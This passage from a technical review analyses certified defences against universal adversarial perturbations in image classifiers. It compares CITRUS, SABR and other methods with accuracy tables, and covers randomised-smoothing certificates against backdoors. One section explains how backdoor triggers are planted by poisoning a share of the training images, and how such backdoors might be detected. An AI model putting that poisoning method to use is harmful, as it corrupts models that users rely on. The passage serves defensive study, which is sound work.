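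SABR trains each image on the perturbation that is worst for that image, while CITRUS trains it on the perturbations that are worst for its neighbours in the batch. In the earlier example with inputs A and B, if |δ| ≤ 1, τ = 0.2, and the attacks find −0.8 for A and 0.8 for B, SABR tests A on the box from −1 to −0.6, where its margin is −0.3, and B on the box from 0.6 to 1, where its margin falls to −0.9. CITRUS swaps the boxes, so the margins are at least 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, and the total loss is 0.77 instead of 2.10. Training on this lower loss changes the network little, which is appropriate if the goal is only to prevent one δ from flipping both inputs.

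A batch of B images needs B(B − 1) boxes. Xu and Singh use batches of five, so each batch has 20 boxes, compared with five for SABR. The total work per pass through the data grows roughly in proportion to B, because larger batches mean fewer batches per pass.

Training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 took 1,185 minutes with CITRUS, about five times as long as the roughly 238 minutes with SABR on the same hardware. Xu and Singh report a factor of 4.21, but that figure matches the 1,004 minutes CITRUS took at 2/255. Training on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, took almost 60 hours.

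### Steps without a guarantee

The interval bounds in step 3 are sound for each box. Adding up the losses instead of taking the largest also gives a valid upper bound, since losses are never negative. But the boxes may leave out perturbations that cause failures. The attack may not find the worst perturbation for xⱼ, and even if it does, a small box around that point can exclude most of xⱼ's failure region.

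A two-pixel example shows how this can go wrong. Let each coordinate of δ = (δ₁, δ₂) lie between −1 and 1, and take two inputs with the margins

- P: 0.5 − δ₁;
- Q: 0.5 − δ₂.

With τ = 0.2, an attack that leaves irrelevant pixels unchanged finds (0.8, 0) for P and (0, 0.8) for Q. When CITRUS swaps these perturbations, both margins stay at or above 0.3 throughout the boxes, so the training loss is low. Yet δ = (1, 1) makes both margins −0.5, so the network misclassifies both inputs under the same perturbation and the UAP accuracy is 0. Theorem 2 covers this case because (1, 1) lies in Q's failure region. The training loss is low anyway because CITRUS replaces that region with a box around a single point.

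Real networks use many of the same pixels for different images, so the attacks on those images may point in more similar directions than they do here. Still, the guarantees come only from verifying the trained network, not from a low CITRUS loss. Xu and Singh use RACoon for this verification.

### Certified accuracies

The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified average UAP accuracy, both in percent. The certified figures are Xu and Singh's averages over groups of five images, which tend to be lower than those for larger groups.

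| Dataset and ε | IBP | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84 / 98.12 | 99.23 / 98.37 | 99.19 / 98.65 | 99.27 / 98.41 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67 / 94.76 | 98.75 / 95.37 | 98.53 / 95.24 | 99.04 / 95.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 59.41 | 79.24 / 65.38 | 79.76 / 66.62 | 83.45 / 66.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 39.05 | 52.38 / 41.57 | 52.82 / 40.90 | 63.12 / 39.88 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 18.50 | 28.85 / 21.53 | 28.98 / 24.71 | 35.62 / 26.27 |

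CITRUS has the highest standard accuracy in all five rows, with a lead of 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It also has the highest certified accuracy in three of them, but by only 0.24 to 1.56 points. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 1.69 points below SABR's and less than a point above plain IBP's. Training for shared perturbations therefore mainly improves accuracy on unperturbed images, while certified accuracy stays similar.

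The smallest differences are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CITRUS's lead over TAPS is 36 images in 10,000, and the table doesn't include the spread over repeated training runs. For each method, Xu and Singh also used the best result for any architecture in the original paper, so the networks may differ in architecture as well as training. *CTBENCH* (2024) provides a common library for certified training methods, which could be used to repeat the comparison under equal conditions.

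The choice of verifier may matter more than the factors above. At 8/255, CITRUS's certified accuracy is 23 points below its standard accuracy, compared with 11 points for SABR. Either the CITRUS network is less robust relative to its accuracy, or RACoon's bounds on it are looser.

Suresh and colleagues' results on small MNIST networks at ε = 0.15 suggest that loose verification could explain much of the difference. RACoon certified slightly less on the CITRUS network than on the SABR network, but RABBit, a stronger verifier, certified 11 points more. The same might happen on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

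### Per-input certificates for similar networks

Part of SABR's certified UAP accuracy comes from images that are robust individually. Müller and colleagues report standard accuracies of 79.52% and 52.00% on CIFAR-10, close to those of the SABR networks in Xu and Singh's table, so the radii are presumably 2/255 and 8/255. The per-input certified accuracies are 62.57% and 35.25%, compared with certified UAP accuracies of 65.38% and 41.57%. For TAPS on TinyImageNet at 1/255, Mao and colleagues report a per-input certified accuracy of 22%, compared with a certified UAP accuracy of 24.71%.

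The differences of about 3 to 6 points are a rough estimate of what sharing δ adds, because the SABR networks are not identical and the certificates come from different verifiers. Still, the per-input figures show that SABR and TAPS get most of their certified UAP accuracy without using the shared perturbation. Xu and Singh give no per-input figures for CITRUS, so it is unclear how much per-input robustness their method loses to gain standard accuracy.

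### What happens if an image also gets its own box

CITRUS leaves out the box around each image's own worst perturbation. To test this choice, Xu and Singh trained another CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with those boxes included. This lowered standard accuracy from 63.12% to 50.24% and raised certified accuracy only from 39.88% to 40.06%. This network resembles one trained with SABR.

This is because the loss from an image's own box was much larger than the combined loss from the four boxes based on other images, so it dominated the updates. One of those four boxes usually accounted for most of their combined loss. This fits the idea that an image shares a dangerous perturbation with only a few others, although one box could also dominate for other reasons.

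Xu and Singh also varied the size of the boxes from 0.3 to 0.9 times ε. Larger boxes tended to raise certified accuracy and lower standard accuracy, as expected if they cover more of the failure regions but loosen the bounds. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 10 had a similar effect. Certified accuracy was low with batches of two, where each image is exposed to only one other image's perturbation, but it rose quickly as batches grew and then levelled off.

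### Universal adversarial training

Developers can also train against the universal loss with attacks alone. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a method, UAT, that keeps one perturbation throughout training and alternates between updating the weights to lower the loss and updating the perturbation to raise it. A faster version makes both updates at once and takes almost no more computation than ordinary training. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation updated so gradually can keep up with the changing weights. Their shared adversarial training instead computes a new perturbation for each group of images in every batch.

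Both approaches preserve standard accuracy far better than certified training does. Mummadi and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 network that had 93.25% accuracy and searched for the smallest universal perturbation that caused 75% errors. The smallest they found had a radius of 14.9 on a scale of 0 to 255. Training with groups of 64 images raised this to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 with accuracy reduced to 90%. Like their other radii, these are only upper bounds on the true minimum.

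Xu and Singh could certify almost no robustness for networks of this kind on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Class-wise UAT uses a separate perturbation for each class.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified average UAP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input adversarial (PGD) | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| UAT | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise UAT | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

(The introduction of the paper gives CITRUS's certified figure as 35.62%. That number is its standard accuracy on TinyImageNet, so it is probably a copying error.)

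These low certificates may come mostly from loose bounds. Adversarial training lowers the loss at particular perturbations but does nothing to keep the intervals inside the network narrow, so many ReLUs may remain uncertain. Mummadi and colleagues' attacks on their own networks suggest that the true accuracy could be much higher. The comparison shows only that CITRUS trades 32 points of standard accuracy for 38 points of certified accuracy. A developer has to make that trade only if they need a proof rather than resistance to known attacks.

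### The defence comparison by Zeng and colleagues

Zeng and colleagues also compare training methods on ResNet-4B, in the experiment whose CIFAR-10 label looked doubtful earlier. Two discrepancies with other CIFAR-10 results support that doubt. The IBP implementation they use reaches a standard accuracy of only 48.94% at 8/255 in Xu and Singh's table, but 98.64% in this experiment. An adversarially trained ResNet-4B has a certified accuracy of 0% at 3/255 in Zeng and colleagues' other CIFAR-10 results, but 30.67% at 16/255 in this experiment.

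The appendix repeats the CIFAR-10 label without explaining the numbers. The accuracies resemble those for MNIST, although the listed network takes three colour channels and MNIST images have one. Comparing the columns can still be informative if all the networks used the same dataset, but the percentages should not count as CIFAR-10 results.

| Training | Certified UAP accuracy at 16/255 | Lowest accuracy under three attacks |
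|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.33% | 98.62% |
| Per-input adversarial, FGSM | 27.33% | 98.87% |
| Per-input adversarial, PGD | 30.67% | 98.82% |
| UAT with FGSM | 24.00% | 98.82% |
| UAT with PGD | 28.99% | 98.89% |
| IBP | 95.66% | 98.59% |

The six networks have similar accuracy under attack, but their certified accuracy ranges from almost 0 to 96%. IBP's certified accuracy is 65 points higher than that of the best adversarial training method, which agrees with Xu and Singh's finding that training on bounds matters far more for certification than training on attacks.

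Zeng and colleagues are surprised that UAT gives lower certified accuracy than per-input adversarial training. But the differences are 3.3 and 1.7 points, and the standard deviations for the per-input networks are about 6 points, so three runs cannot establish a ranking. They also write that UAT gives higher certified accuracy at 80/255, but all the adversarially trained networks have 0% certified accuracy in their table for that radius. UAT did improve accuracy under attack there, where the lowest figure was 97.50% for UAT with PGD and 95.13% for per-input PGD training.

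### Work from 2025

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repair existing networks without computing any UAPs. They observed that in deep layers, a UAP concentrates activity in a few units, which lowers the layer's entropy. Their method perturbs a small set of clean images to lower this entropy directly, then fine-tunes the network to classify the perturbed images correctly.

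On a ResNet50 for ImageNet, the repair took eight minutes and reduced the success rate of a targeted universal attack, which tries to make the network predict one chosen class, from 71.4% to 0.2%. Accuracy under the attack rose from 13.4% to 61.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 2 points. This network is much larger than any in the certification experiments, but its robustness was tested with attacks rather than proven.

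*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee et al., 2025) extends certified training to variational autoencoders, which encode an input as a probability distribution and reconstruct data from a sample from that distribution. The method bounds the worst reconstruction error over a separate region around each input, as SABR and IBP do for classifiers, and does not use the constraint that a universal attacker must apply the same perturbation to every input.

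## Backdoor triggers and misread digit strings

A backdoor attacker chooses a pattern, called the trigger, before the network is trained, whereas a universal attacker searches for a perturbation that fools a finished network. The backdoor attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and gives those images the label of a target class. The trained network then classifies clean images normally but predicts the target class when an image contains the trigger.

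UAP certificates depend only on the trained network and a batch of inputs, so they also cover backdoor triggers. If an attacker adds the same trigger to every input, changing no pixel by more than ε, the network still classifies at least the certified share of the batch correctly. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or have the training data.

### Two triggers on MNIST

A working backdoor limits certified accuracy. If a trigger sends every image to class 0, the certified UAP accuracy of a balanced ten-class batch is at most 10% at any radius that permits the trigger. A certified accuracy of 80% therefore proves that no such trigger exists within the radius. A low certified accuracy could be due to a trigger, an ordinary UAP, or loose bounds.

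Zeng and colleagues planted two kinds of trigger in a small convolutional MNIST network, each time poisoning 20% of the training data. The faint trigger changed no pixel by more than 5/255. The poisoned network's certified accuracy collapsed before the perturbation radius reached 5/255, but that of the same network trained on clean data did not. In the earlier comparison, a clean network of this design still had a certified accuracy of 86.33% at 6/255.

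The collapse may come early because a weaker copy of the trigger already works, or because the bounds on the poisoned network are loose. Anyone who knows the trigger can check the first explanation by running the network on images with the trigger at, for example, 80% strength. A user who has only a suspicious network, without the trigger or an unpoisoned version for comparison, would get a low certificate with no obvious cause.

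The other trigger came from BadNets, an early backdoor attack, and changed pixels by up to 255/255. Zeng and colleagues trained one poisoned network from scratch and fine-tuned another from a clean one. The certificates for both looked like those for clean networks. The trigger exceeds the permitted perturbation size at radii where the certificates are informative.

Tighter bounds would not solve this. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the software clips values outside that range. At ε = 1, an attacker can add 1 to every pixel and turn every image white. The network then gives the same answer every time, so its true UAP accuracy cannot exceed the share of images in the largest class, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

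### Finding the target class

For strong triggers, Zeng and colleagues propose a workaround that inspects the training data instead of a finished network:

1. Train ten ResNet-4B networks on the suspect data with different random seeds, using adversarial training with perturbations of up to 16/255.
2. Compute certificates for 100 images of random noise, separately for each class.
3. Average each class's certified rate over the ten networks. A class with an unusually high rate is the suspected target.

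They tested this on CIFAR-10 with BadNets triggers and target class 0. Only class 0 had a high rate, and that rate increased with the share of poisoned images. They report similar results for two other attacks, Smooth and ℓ2-invisible.

Their explanation is that adversarial training pushes a network towards features that small perturbations cannot destroy. A strong trigger is such a feature and is easy to learn, so the network associates it strongly with the target class. The warning sign here is therefore a high certificate for one class, whereas in the test with the faint trigger it was a low certificate for the whole batch.

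Noise has no true class, so the method presumably treats each class in turn as the correct one. A class's certified rate then cannot exceed the share of unperturbed noise images that the network assigns to that class, so the ten rates for one network sum to at most 100%. A high rate for class 0 means the network assigns most noise images to class 0 and continues to do so under small perturbations.

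That could also happen without a backdoor, since a network has to assign noise to some class. The link with the share of poisoned images suggests that the trigger was responsible in these tests. But all three attacks targeted class 0, so the tests do not show whether the method would find other targets equally well. Zeng and colleagues also give no threshold for raising an alarm and no error rates.

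The method is therefore a detection heuristic. Each certificate is sound for the noise images, but no theorem shows that a high rate implies a backdoor or that a lower rate implies clean data. An attacker who knows about the test might design a trigger that adversarial training does not reinforce. The method also requires the training set and a lot of computation, with ten training runs that each make 500 passes through the data using a seven-step attack.

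### Certificates that require control of training

Another group of methods gives actual guarantees against backdoors by applying randomised smoothing to the training process. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add random noise to the whole training set many times, train a separate network on each noisy copy, and combine the networks' predictions. Let δ₁, …, δᵣ be the patterns that the attacker added to r training images. If

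√(‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δᵣ‖₂²) < R,

the combined classifier gives the same prediction for a test image, with or without a trigger, as it would have given if the training images had not contained the patterns. The defender calculates R from how strongly the networks agree.

RAB guarantees that the planted patterns did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong, for example because the trigger is also an ordinary UAP. The definition removes only the patterns from the training images, so the comparison set apparently keeps any labels that the attacker changed. A UAP certificate instead bounds the errors and does not depend on how many training images the attacker poisoned.

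The number of poisoned training images matters a great deal in RAB's condition. A trigger that changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 5/255 has a Euclidean length of about 0.55. Planting it in 20% of the 60,000 training images makes the left side of the condition √12,000 × 0.55, or about 60. With Gaussian noise, the earlier formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) applies to the whole training set as if it were one long input. Even if 1,000 trained networks all agreed, R would be only about 2.5σ at 99.9% confidence. For R to reach 60, σ would have to be about 24 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would make the images unusable. However, RAB can cover a full-strength patch if it appears in only a few training images, which a UAP certificate cannot do.

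Weber and colleagues acknowledge that training so many neural networks takes a lot of computation, although the training runs can run in parallel. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples, they found an efficient exact algorithm that needs no sampling.

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also smooths training and prediction together, but it limits the number of values the attacker changes rather than the size of the changes. The count includes pixels and labels in the training set and pixels in the test image. Adding a nine-pixel patch to 100 training images, relabelling those images, and adding the patch to one test image counts as 900 + 100 + 9 = 1,009 changes, however bright the patch is.

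Rose and Oprea (2026) present a more general framework in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. It sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples and on changes to their features, their labels and the test input. It also combines noise with random subsampling of the training data, and includes RAB as the special case without subsampling. Subsampling helps when poisoned examples are rare. If 60 of 60,000 images carry a trigger, about 90% of random samples of 100 images contain none of them. If 20% of the images carry it, only about two samples in ten billion contain none.

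CRFL, by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), applies smoothing to federated learning, in which many participants jointly train a model, each using their own data. Zeng and colleagues object that smoothing methods of this kind need access to the training data and apply only to particular learning algorithms. The guarantees are also probabilistic, like those of smoothing at test time. None of these methods can certify a downloaded, pretrained network.

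### Worst-case Hamming distance

A shared perturbation can come from a faulty scanner as well as an attacker, since the scanner may add the same distortion to every character it reads. Banerjee and Singh consider a network that reads a string of binary digits by classifying an image of each digit. They ask how large the Hamming distance between the true string and the recognised string, which is the number of positions at which they differ, can become if the scanner adds the same δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, to every image.

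With only two possible digits, every classification error produces the other digit, so the Hamming distance is just the number of errors. For k images,

worst-case Hamming distance = k − min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (number of images classified correctly).

A verifier for UAP accuracy can therefore solve this problem with almost no changes. Let I be the set of images that the per-input verifier could not prove robust. For each image in I, the binary variable zᵢ is 1 when the linear bounds guarantee a correct answer at δ. The integer program maximises |I| − Σ zᵢ over the permitted δ. Loose bounds can only make this maximum too high, so it is a sound upper limit on the number of misread digits.

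The two-class problem also simplifies RACoon's joint refinement because each image has only one rival class, leaving only one combination of rivals to tune for.

Banerjee and Singh tested strings of 20 digits. The table gives the proven limit on the number of misread digits, averaged over ten strings, so lower is better.

| Network and training | ε | Per-input verifier | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
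|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 0.10 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| Small, adversarial | 0.12 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Small, DiffAI | 0.15 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Small, IBP | 0.14 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Small, COLT | 0.20 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Medium, IBP | 0.30 | 12 | 11 | 3 |

RACoon's largest improvement over Zeng and colleagues' method is on the medium network, where the limit on misread digits falls from 11 to 3. Banerjee and Singh call this a 40% reduction, which is the drop of 8 divided by the 20 digits in the string, but relative to the earlier limit of 11 the reduction is 73%. On the first three networks the limit falls by only 2, and with standard training the scanner might still misread 16 of the 20 digits. RACoon took between 1.75 and 4.43 seconds per string.

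Sharing δ while keeping the slopes fixed lowers the limit by at most one digit on any of the six networks. The rest of RACoon's gain comes from tuning the slopes, but the experiment does not include a per-input verifier with tuned slopes. In Banerjee and Singh's tests of UAP accuracy, per-input tuning alone accounted for much of the improvement on IBP networks, and it may also account for much of the gain here.

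The Hamming distance counts errors in all positions equally, which may not suit a string that represents a number. Misreading three digits of a 20-digit binary number can change its value by as much as 917,504 if they are the first three, but by at most 7 if they are the last three. Banerjee and Singh mention the difference between the true and recognised numbers as another property that RACoon could bound. One way is to multiply each possible error in the integer program by its position's value. The maximum is then a sound upper bound on the difference, although it may be too high because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

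### Patches, rotations and rescaling

The certificates require the same δ to be added to every page. A scanner that brightens each pixel by a fixed amount does this, but a dead pixel gives the same reading for every page, so the size of the change it causes depends on what the page contains.

A patch that covers part of an image raises the same problem. Setting a pixel to 1 adds 0.8 if its original value was 0.2, but 0.1 if it was 0.9. In MNIST the corners are nearly always black, so a patch there changes almost every image in the same way, but this isn't true of colour photographs. Zeng and colleagues list patches and other perturbations of unlimited size as an open problem.

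For small patches, a verifier could make the patch's pixel values the shared variable, with each value between 0 and 1, and leave the rest of the image fixed. The linear bounds would then be functions of the patch, and the same kind of integer program would apply. A 3 × 3 patch can occupy 676 positions in an MNIST image, so the verifier would have to repeat the calculation for each position and report the lowest result. The bounds might still be too loose to be useful, since each patch pixel varies over its whole range.

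Real perturbations may also change before they reach the network. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, consider attacks such as a sticker on a camera lens, which may shift or turn. They measured how often a randomly transformed perturbation still fooled the network on more than a set share of images. For an ImageNet network and rotations of up to 20 degrees, an ordinary UAP never passed this test, while a perturbation from their own method passed it 93.2% of the time. For shifts of up to two pixels, the figures were 35.9% and 97.1%.

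A certificate can still cover a perturbation that has been rotated or shifted. These operations move pixel values or average neighbouring ones, so the largest change does not grow. If every input receives the same transformed pattern, that pattern is another permitted δ. But scaling up its values can take the perturbation outside the certified radius. For example, a perturbation of 10/255 that becomes 5% stronger reaches 10.5/255, which a certificate for 10/255 does not cover.

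The guarantee also fails if the pattern rotates between inputs, whereas a per-input certificate would still hold. In the earlier margins for inputs A and B, ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.3 and 0.1 − δ, suppose δ is the change to the left pixel of a two-pixel image. The pattern (0.5, −0.5) makes the network misclassify B. Rotated by 180 degrees, it becomes (−0.5, 0.5) and makes the network misclassify A. One sticker can therefore cause both errors if it rotates between the images, even though the pair's UAP accuracy is 1 of 2.
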